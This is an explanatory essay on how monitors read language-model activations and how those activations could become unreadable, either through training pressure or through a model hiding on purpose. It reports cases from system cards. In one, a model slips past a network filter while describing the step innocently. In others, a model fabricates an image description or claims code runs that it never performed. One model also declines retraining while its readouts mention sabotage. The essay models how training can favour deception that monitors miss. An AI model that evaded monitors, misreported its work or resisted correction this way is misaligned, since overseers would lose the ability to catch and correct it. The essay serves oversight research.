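# Selection pressure and deliberate concealment: two ways a model's internals could become unreadable

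## What can be read from a network's activations?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. They turn their input into long lists of numbers, transform those lists through many layers, and turn the result back into text. Some researchers want to detect misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, even when its text shows no sign of the problem. One way is to examine its activations, the numbers computed between input and output. An internal monitor is any tool that takes activations as input and returns a judgement, such as "this answer is deceptive".

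Internal monitors depend on a model's activations staying readable. Training may happen to favour activations that monitors cannot read (selection for opacity), or a model that represents the fact that its activations are being read may hide them on purpose (deliberate concealment). Judging either possibility requires knowing what activations are and how well current tools read them.

### Weights, activations and training

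A network's weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and a large model has billions of them. They stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer while processing an input, so they change with the input. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a vector, h, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The last layer's vector at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

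Training usually works by gradient descent. Developers define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. A computer works out how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many times. In the first stage of training, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next token of existing text. Reinforcement learning usually comes later: the model produces whole answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

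In both stages, the score usually depends only on the output, so activations can take any form that leads to good output, even one that people can't interpret.

Many models also write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone with access can read it, but it may not include everything that influenced the answer.

### Tools that read activations

The simplest internal monitor is a probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on activations to detect one concept. It computes

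σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The function σ converts w·h + b into a score between 0 and 1. For example, if a toy network has three activations, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.2, then w·h is 0.5, adding b gives 0.7, and the score is about 0.67. To find w and b, researchers collect activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and fit the probe by gradient descent. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h extends along it.

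A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. Sparse autoencoders, which are trained without labels, express each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one recognisable concept. The dictionaries can have millions of entries, too many for people to interpret by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models write an explanation of each entry.

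Other tools put activations into words. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using a dataset that pairs activations with questions and answers. Researchers must therefore already know what the activations in the dataset encode. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by training two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, writes a short description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the prediction closely matches the original, on the reasoning that if a description allows a close match, it must contain much of the activation's information.

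The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reconstruct activations imperfectly, scoring 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average activation every time and 1 means exact recovery. The reconstruction goal does not itself require readable English, so the researchers kept the descriptions interpretable by first training both copies on text summaries and by adding a KL penalty, a training term that keeps a model's outputs close to those of a reference model.

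Some evidence suggests that the descriptions track something real. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet, the NLA's text described a plan to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. Researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, converted the edit back into activations and added it to the network. In about half of the attempts, this steered the rhyme towards "mouse" or "house", as intended. In a separate exercise, an auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% of the time with other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

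NLAs also produce false details. One description of the couplet included a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the theme of the passage, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. NLAs also need a lot of compute because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they read. Anthropic considers this too slow for large-scale monitoring during training, so probes, which need little compute, are used instead.

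### How often an alarm is real

A monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags by mistake. Lowering the score needed to flag a case raises both rates.

A monitor's true positive rate and false positive rate don't by themselves give the chance that an alarm is real, because that also depends on how common bad cases are. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 999. About 9% of the 1,094 alarms are therefore real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about 49%.

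A monitor with these figures is still useful. It narrows 100,000 answers to about 1,100 for review and misses five deceptive ones. But someone has to review them, since acting automatically on every alarm would treat about ten honest answers as deceptive for each deceptive one caught.

### What internal monitors find in current models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed results from internal monitors in its system cards, long documents on the testing of each release. In June, it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. During most of the later stages of training, the company ran probes on every transcript to detect dishonesty, emotions, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. A Claude-based system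 sorted the transcripts with the highest probe scores, and staff read the most worrying ones. A Claude-based investigator with an NLA then searched the flagged transcripts for places where the NLA's readout differed from the written reasoning. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems found this way, but never used probe scores as a direct training signal.

Several disagreements involved broken rules. In one test, the instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked the model's first attempt. The model's written reasoning called its next step a check on whether the network was reachable, but the command got around the filter, and the NLA's text at those tokens described a deliberate bypass. In another test, the model received a placeholder instead of an image and described the missing image in detail, while the readouts repeatedly referred to fabrication.

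Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a similar case from an early snapshot of that model. In a coding session where it could not run code, the model rewrote a game's computer opponent and reported that "in my runs" the second version won decisively. The readout included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

In cases like these, outsiders can confirm that the answer was false without looking inside the network. The readout adds evidence that the network represented the falsehood as it wrote, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. This evidence is limited because, by Anthropic's own account, an NLA description shows that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it reasons about the concept or acts on it. In one simulated conversation, an investigator asked the model to consent to retraining. The model calmly declined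 and disavowed sabotage, while the readouts contained phrases about weighing sabotage. Since the whole conversation was about autonomy and retraining, those phrases may reflect the topic rather than any inclination of the model's.

Signs of test awareness are more common, and researchers can check for them across many transcripts. Test awareness is one part of situational awareness, a model's knowledge that it is a model, is being trained or tested, and may be monitored. Anthropic reported in May that NLA readouts indicated test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding, though the model never mentioned a test. The rate was 26% on problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them for training. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so these percentages can't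 be checked against the true rates. However, the readings did fall, as expected, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test inputs to be more realistic.

The June card also reports on grader awareness, meaning representations of whoever or whatever will score the work. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each coding transcript of a somewhat different version of Mythos 5, ran the NLA on them and had a Claude model judge the descriptions. Grader awareness was widespread in training tasks whose graders were easier to exploit, increased during training and was almost never mentioned in the text. A monitor that checked only the chain of thought for references to nonexistent instructions flagged far fewer episodes.

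Because NLAs invent details, the company then tried a second method. It subtracted the activations for a plain sentence about writing code from those for a sentence that mentioned grading, and measured how closely the transcripts' activations aligned with the difference. Transcripts that the NLA had marked as grader-aware aligned more closely. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their matching results are stronger evidence than any single transcript.

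Anthropic released its newest models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Three days later, the forum writer cheema discussed their system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). In 43% of the transcripts from the card's automated behavioural audit, a judge concluded from internal readouts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema thinks the measure is unclear in the card, which has little estimate of whether test awareness makes behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The direction matters because, if models behave better when they represent a situation as a test, good audit results overstate how safe they are in ordinary use.

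### Are internals harder to fake than words?

Much of the interest in internal monitors comes from the argument that activations are harder to fake than text. A capable deceptive system can write whatever its overseers want to read. Developers also reward text that sounds friendly and honest, so a model can learn to sound that way regardless of what is happening inside it. But the network computes its answer from its activations, so replacing them with innocent-looking ones would tend to spoil the computation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

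Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed this and also made the stronger claim that interpretability was the only realistic path to such reliability. Nanda publicly gave up both beliefs in 2025, writing that the argument about faking is right about the problem with judging a model by its behaviour, but that people who make it don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Networks store more concepts than they have dimensions, so concepts overlap, and the tools that separate them leave errors. Proving that a model is not deceptive is harder still, because a search that finds no trace of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. Current tools explain far less than that. An NLA with a reconstruction score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation in one layer's activations unexplained.

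These objections hold even if no model ever hides anything. Nanda thought that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to give very high reliability against systems much more capable than people. He still saw value in interpretability, because a monitor that makes different mistakes from a behavioural test is worth using alongside it.

Activations may have a larger advantage over a model's words than Nanda's summary suggests, at least in deployed systems. Much of the evidence that simple questioning can expose a model's hidden aims comes from research models that were trained little on how they sound, and companies put far more effort into this for commercial models. The system cards are compatible with both views. They report a good deal from activations that the model's text leaves out, but Anthropic treats most of it as leads that need checking by other means.

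### What "unreadable" can mean

Information that shapes an answer cannot be missing from the activations. If two inputs produced exactly the same activations throughout the network, the model would have the same probability of giving each possible answer to both. Information theory states the point as the data processing inequality. Let C be some fact about the input, such as whether it contains signs of a test. Let H be all the activations and Y the answer. C can affect Y only by way of H, and it follows that

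I(C;Y) ≤ I(C;H),

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose half of the inputs contain signs of a test, and the model always refuses on those and always complies on the rest. The answer then reveals one full bit about C, and the activations must hold at least that bit.

The guarantee covers the activations as a whole, so a probe that reads one layer at one token may miss the information. The inequality also applies to monitors. A monitor computes its reading from H, so it can lose information about C but cannot add any. The inequality does not account for how hard the information is to extract, so a monitor can lose any practical way of reading information that is still in H. An encrypted file, for example, retains all its contents, but reading them without the key is impractical. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions,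 someone can plant behaviour in certain kinds of model so that no efficient test will detect it.

A low reading from a monitor can therefore have different causes. One is that the information may be present in another encoding. If further training moves the representation of deception to a direction perpendicular to a probe's w, the score stops responding to deception, but a new probe trained on fresh examples might detect it immediately. Readability in this sense depends on the tool. Anthropic found nothing usable when it looked for grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, although NLAs and contrasting sentences both detected it in the same model. The company suspected that its dictionaries lacked the right entries or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate.

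The representation may instead be dormant, as when a model misbehaves only if a certain cue appears. On inputs without the cue, the computation behind the misbehaviour does not run, so even a perfect tool would find no trace of it in the activations. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the hidden behaviour does not affect the answer on those inputs. The weights still store the behaviour, and testers need different inputs more than they need a better probe.

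The network may also never have represented the concept distinctly. For example, a model rewarded in training for pleasing customers may pick up dozens of small habits of phrasing that together give false reassurance, with nothing in the network that represents "this is untrue". Each habit affects the activations, but a deception probe has no single representation to detect, so its low score would be accurate even though the customer gets a false answer.

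## What separates selection from deliberate concealment?

A probe can miss deception because the network encodes it in a different direction from the one the probe reads. The probe's score doesn't show how that encoding arose. Two possible explanations are selection for opacity and deliberate concealment, which differ in whether the training process or the model itself searches for an encoding the probe will miss.

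### Where the search happens

In selection, each update by the training algorithm in effect compares variants of the model and favours those that score better. If a monitor's readings count towards the score, training can keep changes that lower those readings while the behaviour stays bad, even if the model has no information about the monitor.

In deliberate concealment, the model itself searches for a way to avoid detection while it processes an input. Its activations represent a monitor and the consequences of an alarm, and it uses this information to change how it represents whatever the monitor would flag. This can happen long after training has ended, with the weights fixed.

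*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve computer programs, contains a clear case of selection without intent. Charles Ofria, who was studying how simulated organisms cope with high mutation rates, wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, Ofria's system measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted the mutant if it outpaced its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while, then rose. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating in the test environment while replicating ever faster outside it. Ofria made the test environment more like the normal one, which helped but did not end the rise. Ofria finally stopped it by tracking each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have out-replicated its ancestors.

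Repeated mutation and deletion had produced these organisms' way of evading the test, and nothing in them represented Ofria or the test's purpose. As *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023) points out, searching them for deceptive thinking could not have solved the problem, because they had none.

### Two counterfactual tests

Under either explanation, removing the proposed cause would prevent the opacity. Researchers can apply a training test, asking whether the opacity would still arise if the monitor had no influence on training, and a knowledge test, asking whether it would still arise if the model did not know about the monitor. Together, the tests have four possible outcomes.

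| Would it arise without the monitor's influence on training? | Would it arise without the model's knowledge of the monitor? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Selection for opacity, as with Ofria's organisms |
| Yes | No | Deliberate concealment, for example by a model that learned about monitors from ordinary text |
| No | No | Both are necessary, for example when training rewards a model's own attempts to hide |
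| Yes | Yes | Neither is necessary |

If a model's internals remain unreadable when selection pressure alone is removed, and also when deliberate concealment alone is removed, the opacity may have some other source, or both causes may be present and either would be enough alone. To tell these apart, researchers would have to remove both causes at once and see whether the opacity remains.

The training test also has to cover indirect influence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) discusses developers who use a monitor of written reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks. No model's reward depends on the monitor, yet over several training runs the fixes might favour reasoning that the monitor doesn't catch. Anthropic influences training in the same indirect way when it fixes training problems that its probes reveal, though this influence is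 much weaker than using the probe scores as a reward.

The best-documented cases of opacity caused by neither selection pressure nor deliberate concealment come from written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues explain that during reinforcement learning, a chain of thought can drift away from readable English because, as with activations, usually nobody scores it directly. Some experimental architectures reason in internal vectors and may not need to write anything down. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another cause, a reward that fails to capture what the developers wanted, and lists it separately from pressure from a monitor during training.

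*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a leading model, in September, the company reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and a much larger set of tasks that the model can complete without writing out any reasoning. Press reports pointed to a "looped" design that lets the model do more of its reasoning internally, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. If the design is responsible, the reasoning would have moved out of the text even if no monitor had influenced training and the model had never learned of one.

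Activations can become unreadable in similar ways, for instance when ordinary further training shifts a representation so that an old probe no longer reads it correctly. In a loose sense, training has selected these variants too, but it selected them for being faster or more accurate than the alternatives. The loss of readability was a by-product, so taking the monitor out of training would not prevent it.

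### Hubinger's two requirements

Evan Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) treats resistance to training and resistance to a scheming model as separate requirements for interpretability methods. It sets out eight levels of skill at understanding networks. The easier levels concern questions about single components, such as what one part of the network does, while the harder ones concern questions about the whole network, such as whether a certain property exists anywhere in it.

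Hubinger calls a tool "robust-to-training" if it stays accurate even when developers train directly on its output. Suppose a tool correctly reports that a model cares about gold coins, and developers add a term to the loss that penalises this report. If the tool is robust, they end up with a model that doesn't care about gold coins. Otherwise, they may get a model that still cares about them, but the tool no longer reports it.

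The other requirement is that a tool works on deceptive models. Hubinger uses "deceptive" narrowly, for a model that looks aligned because it is playing along with training, based on some understanding of the process and how to manipulate it. A model that says false things isn't necessarily deceptive in this sense. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk Hubinger gave the same year, describes a model that has repeatedly seen programmers make a certain bug and reproduces it, even though in some sense it knows how to write the correct code.

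In the scheme, level 6 requires tools that find dangerous properties anywhere in a non-deceptive model and still work when developers train on their results. Level 7 requires tools that find these properties in a deceptive model, but developers need not be able to train on the results. Only level 8 requires both. Meeting one requirement doesn't meet the other, because withstanding selection pressure from training is a different problem from withstanding deliberate concealment by the model.

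Gradient descent can change every weight directly, and training uses far more computation than answering a question. Gradient descent may therefore exploit flaws in a tool that no model could exploit by changing how it thinks. A tool that reads even a deceptive model accurately could fail once developers train on its output, so Hubinger says level 7 would let them identify deception but not necessarily remove it.

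Gradient descent moves in small, local steps. With good enough tools, researchers could check whether each step made the network more readable or merely exploited a weakness in the tool. But a deceptive model can hide its thinking without any change to its weights, by changing how it approaches a problem. Hubinger thinks this might work even if the model has little understanding of how the network encodes its thoughts. A tool that has held up through extensive training on non-deceptive models may never have been tested against this kind of concealment.

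Hubinger guesses that a deceptive model is a harder adversary than gradient descent, because gradient descent is a simple process, while the model may reason as well as a person or better. By analogy, Hubinger thinks people could learn to fool any lie detector that current neuroscience could build, perhaps just by reasoning about how it works. Hubinger acknowledges that the analogy is loose, since researchers have better access to a network's neurons than to a person's, but a model may have more control over its own thinking. The ranking also depends on the model being very capable. A model that can barely influence its own activations would be a much weaker adversary than gradient descent, so experiments are needed to determine which is harder for any particular model.

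A further difficulty with tools that work only on non-deceptive models is that someone has to know the model is not deceptive before trusting the result, and the tools can't establish that. Hubinger suggests checking for a precursor, something a model must have before it can become deceptive, such as the ability to plan far ahead. If training reliably prevents the precursor, nobody has to detect a deceptive model. The approach fails if a model can become deceptive without the precursor.

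### Habits and plans

Suppose training has selected a habit that defeats a monitor, and the model now carries out the habit without representing any monitor. The model isn't trying to defeat the monitor, even though defeating it is why the habit exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about evolution in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Anger exists in humans because angry ancestors had more children, but someone who gets angry after a punch in the nose isn't subconsciously trying to have children.

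*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case where it is hard to tell whether a model concealed information deliberately. Other researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications, and another copy of the model made each decision from the summary. The researchers biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned reward, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to exploit the bias without setting off the monitor. It may have planned to conceal the information each time, or it may have picked up a reflex in how it described certain applicants. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex, because the training task was so narrow, but they think finding out would take further investigation.

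A scale adapted from research on animals distinguishes kinds of deception. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum that plays dead is responding to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent will conclude. The knowledge test works well at the ends of this scale, because opacity like the stick insect's persists whatever the model knows, while opacity like the poker player's depends on the model knowing that someone is watching.

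Researchers could mistake the effects of selection for deliberate concealment. For example, training might produce a model whose activations change whenever the input mentions monitoring, and change back when the mention is removed. The model may only be reacting to a word, even though it looks like it is hiding something on purpose.

To distinguish a learned reflex from deliberate concealment, researchers can vary what the model believes about the monitor as well as whether it knows of one. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets it outside. Similarly, researchers could tell a model that the monitor is broken, or that nobody acts on its alarms. A reflex would probably continue, while concealment that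 depends on the expected consequences should stop.

### Models that seek reward

A model might also aim for high scores and learn along the way what graders dislike. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large business and must choose someone to run it. The candidates include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want the child to be happy with how the business seems to be doing; and schemers, who want control of the business for their own purposes and behave well until they have it.

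A reward-seeking model is like the sycophant. If a monitor's readings affect the model's score, the monitor is another grader for it to satisfy. Hubinger counts sycophants as dishonest but not deceptively aligned, because they have no ulterior motive. A reward-seeking model can still hide deliberately. If it represents the monitor and changes its activations to avoid a lower score, it is acting to avoid the consequences of being read, which is all that deliberate concealment requires. The grader awareness that Anthropic found in Mythos 5 would be one part of such behaviour, but a model can represent a grader without hiding anything from it.

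Here the answer to both tests is probably no. The model would have had no reason to hide from a monitor that didn't affect its score, and it could not have tried to hide from one it didn't know about. But if developers stop using the monitor's readings in the score and the model understands this, a sycophant that seeks only reward has nothing left to gain by hiding, while a schemer still has a reason to hide because an alarm could lead to retraining or prevent its deployment.

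### Deception without deceptive thoughts

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, describes a problem that does not fit neatly into either definition. Suppose developers train a model until it no longer has thoughts that they recognise as deceptive. In *Truth and advantage*, Soares argues that deception would still be useful, because its usefulness is a fact about the world and not about the AI. Training away those thoughts would be like training an AI to avoid any reasoning about the roundness of the Earth. At some point the AI would come across the fact through a line of reasoning it had not learned to avoid.

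Soares illustrates the problem, known as deep deceptiveness, with a deliberately fanciful story. An AI sends experiments to a biology lab, where human operators review long instructions before anyone carries them out. Training has suppressed every thought about avoiding review. The AI still notices that long instructions cause delays, which it treats as an ordinary obstacle. When its usual reasoning stalls, it restates the problem in abstract terms and solves that version, as it would with any hard problem. The solution happens to reduce scrutiny. Every step is also useful for honest work, so developers could not train them away without making the AI much less capable.

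The tests give different results for the two kinds of oversight in the story. The first is the training against recognised signs of deception. Without it, the AI would presumably have thought about the operators openly, so its reasoning no longer matches those signs because of selection. The second is the operators' review. The AI found the way to reduce it through its own problem-solving, so that search happened inside the model, as in deliberate concealment. But the AI never represented hiding as a goal, and it would have reached the same solution without knowing that anyone was monitoring its thoughts.

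*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* extends the argument to deployed AIs. A deployed AI could try one approach after another until something worked, and it may settle on one that works by misleading people. The search would take place through its actions, with no plan to deceive in its activations at any point. The post proposes giving the AI a goal of not deceiving people, on the grounds that it could notice the deception if it were looking for it.

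Both arguments rely on imagined systems, and Soares expects real ones to be stranger than the story. How often a model would take such a route is an open question.

### A difference of degree

The distinction is unclear in these cases partly because a model can know more or less about a monitor. Smith and colleagues treat a system as having a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps predict what the system does. By that standard, concealment is more deliberate the more facts about the monitor it responds to, such as what the monitor reads, how accurate it is and whether anyone acts on its alarms. A model could fall anywhere between a reflex that responds to a single cue and a full strategy that adjusts to all of these facts, even in combinations absent from training.

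Language models are hard to place on this scale. Their apparent beliefs shift with the context, and they often respond to a described situation by playing a role. A model that behaves differently after reading that the monitor is off may believe it or may only be role-playing.

Finding the mechanism inside the network might not show whether selection or deliberate concealment produced it. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* distinguishes algorithmic descriptions, which cover how a system computes something, from intentional ones, which include claims about strategic deception. Researchers could identify activations that respond to mentions of monitoring and still not know whether the model was trying to hide anything.

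Distinguishing selection from deliberate concealment helps developers choose a safeguard, even when the line between them is blurred, because removing a cause helps only if that cause is at work. They can counter selection with a held-out monitor, whose readings never influence training, so training doesn't favour internals that evade it. A model that hides on purpose may try to evade that monitor too if it suspects one exists. Behavioural testing has a similar limit. Smith and colleagues note that developers can measure flattery by observing a model's behaviour and then reduce it with further training, whereas a strategic deceiver might try to subvert the tests. If a new architecture has moved the reasoning out of the text, neither keeping the monitor out of training nor keeping it secret will bring the reasoning back, so developers need a different architecture or a tool that can read the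 new one.

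## How can training favour unreadable internals without intent?

Reinforcement learning can select for unreadable internals whenever a monitor's flags lower the reward. If a model sometimes deceives, its deceptive answers will vary, and some will come with activations that the monitor is less likely to flag. These answers lose less reward, so each update makes them more common relative to the ones the monitor catches. After many updates, the monitor may miss most of the deception that remains.

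### A worked example

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question honestly 90% of the time. In 9% of cases it deceives and the monitor catches it, and in 1% it deceives and the monitor misses it. An honest answer earns a reward of 1. A deceptive answer earns 2, perhaps because the grader scores an impressive false claim higher than a modest true one, but an alarm from the monitor subtracts 3, so caught deception earns −1.

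Each update multiplies the share of each behaviour by exp(0.5 × reward), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. The first update multiplies honesty by about 1.65, caught deception by 0.61 and uncaught deception by 2.72. After rescaling, the shares are 94.8%, 3.5% and 1.7%. Further updates give these results:

| Updates | Honest | Caught deception | Uncaught deception | Monitor's true positive rate |
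|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 95.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 4 | 92.3% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 2% |
| 6 | 81.7% | 0.02% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| 9 | 50% | almost 0 | 50% | almost 0 |
| 12 | 18.2% | almost 0 | 81.8% | almost 0 |

The ratio of uncaught deception to honesty starts at 1/90 and grows by a factor of exp(0.5) at every update. The two are equally common when exp(0.5n) = 90, so n = 2 ln 90, or almost exactly 9 updates. The calculation uses only shares and rewards, so nothing in the model has to aim at evading the monitor.

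The monitor flags 9% of answers at the start, 1.3% after two updates and 0.02% after six, so developers who watched only the flags would see steady progress. But the total share of deceptive answers falls from 10% to about 4% over the first two updates, then climbs to 18% by the sixth. Even when deception is at its lowest, the monitor misses more than two thirds of it.

If the monitor were kept out of the reward, this model would still become deceptive. Every deceptive answer would receive a reward of 2, and deceptive answers would outnumber honest ones within five updates and make up 91% of all answers after nine. But because the two kinds of deception would receive the same reward, the ratio between them would not change, and the monitor would still flag 90% of deceptive answers. With the penalty, only half of the answers are deceptive after nine updates, but the monitor flags almost none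 of those.

This depends on uncaught deception earning more than honesty. If both earned 1, honesty would stay 90 times as common as uncaught deception however long training went on, and the penalty would only remove the deception that the monitor can catch. Neel Nanda makes the related point in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. If the model has an acceptable way to do the task, evading the monitor only has to be harder than switching to that acceptable way. But if the model can only score well by defeating the monitor, the monitor has to be very robust.

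### How realistic is the update rule?

The rule in the example is a version of the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which types with above-average success become more common and the others become rarer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some reinforcement learning updates approach this equation as their steps become very small. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar equation, with random noise, for a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

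Some evidence also comes from full-scale training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator-type equation to predict how behaviours change under GRPO, a common method in which a model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The only inputs are how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning, how much its reward exceeds that of the alternatives, and a learning constant fitted to a single run. The report compares predicted and actual reward gains across 318 runs, and says that changes to the reward function accurately predicted the suppression of misbehaviour. In the same equation, average reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within a group, so selection stops once all the answers score alike. A monitor penalty adds spread between deceptive answers that the grader would otherwise score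 equally.

The figure of nine updates is specific to the example, and other update rules favour whatever is already common. Suppose training adjusts one number for each behaviour, and these numbers determine the shares. A plain policy gradient, the simplest update of this kind, changes each number in proportion to the behaviour's share multiplied by the gap between its reward and the average. The average starts at 0.83, so honesty gets a push of 0.9 × 0.17, or about 0.15, while uncaught deception gets 0.01 × 1.17, or about 0.012. Honesty therefore pulls further ahead at first. Once caught deception has nearly vanished, the average reward is slightly above 1 and honest answers score below it. Uncaught deception then gains the advantage and eventually wins, but much more slowly. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes such "rich-get-richer" effects, which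 make the starting point matter a great deal.

Rarity protects less under the multiplicative rule. If uncaught deception began at one answer in a million, it would need about 27 updates to draw level, only three times as many as if it began at one in a hundred. But training can reinforce only answers that the model produces. A small run might sample 128 answers per update for 100 updates, or 12,800 answers, and would have about a 1% chance of producing a one-in-a-million behaviour even once. Large runs sample far more, so rare variants have more chances to appear.

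### What a KL penalty changes

Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. The reference model, which the outputs must stay close to, is usually the model as it was before this stage. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. Training then maximises

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where R(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum, the KL divergence, is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

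To find the best possible π, define π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the expression above turns it into β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. Since β ln Z doesn't depend on π, the maximum comes when the divergence is zero, so the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(R(y)/β).

In the worked example, the ratio of uncaught deception to honesty at the optimum is exp(1/β)/90. Uncaught deception is therefore more common than honesty when β is below 1/ln 90 (about 0.22). With β = 1, the optimum is 95.8% honesty and 2.9% uncaught deception, and with β = 0.1 it is more than 99% uncaught deception.

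The unpenalised updates pass through these same mixtures. The optimum for any β matches the result of 2/β updates, so in this example a KL penalty works like stopping early. It limits how far selection goes but doesn't make the monitor better at distinguishing honest answers from well-disguised deceptive ones. Even the best choice of β leaves about 4% of answers deceptive, and the monitor misses most of those.

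The threshold of 0.22 is illustrative and is not comparable with the β values in published training runs. It depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would raise it to 2.2. It also depends on the starting shares and assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training may never do.

### Changing the answer or changing the encoding

In the example, training changes how often the model gives each kind of answer. It can also change how the network encodes an answer, so that a monitor gives a different reading for the same text. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) separate these effects in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average value changes between generations.

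Here a trait is anything that gives each pair of prompt and answer a score, s. The trait's level, T, is the average score across everything the model produces. If an update multiplies the probability of a pair by ω and changes its score by Δs, then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs].

The covariance, which Soubki and colleagues call the selection term, is positive if answers with high trait scores become more likely. The remaining part, the transmission term, is the average change in the answers' own scores.

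Suppose the trait is a monitor's alarm, with s = 1 for caught deception and s = 0 for everything else. The first update in the worked example cuts the alarm rate from 9% to 3.5% entirely through selection, because each answer keeps its score. But a probe computes its reading from activations, which depend on the weights. If an update rotates the representation of deception away from the probe's direction, the alarm rate can fall even though the model's answers stay the same. The transmission term accounts for that fall.

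Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation on a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They rewarded quality and gave some answers a trait that the reward ignored. The trait spread when it correlated positively with quality and declined when it correlated negatively. If no answer had the trait, it could not spread.

They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, adding hints from a user that were correct between 10% and 90% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers measured how far a wrong hint pulled the model towards the suggested option. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the changes they observed.

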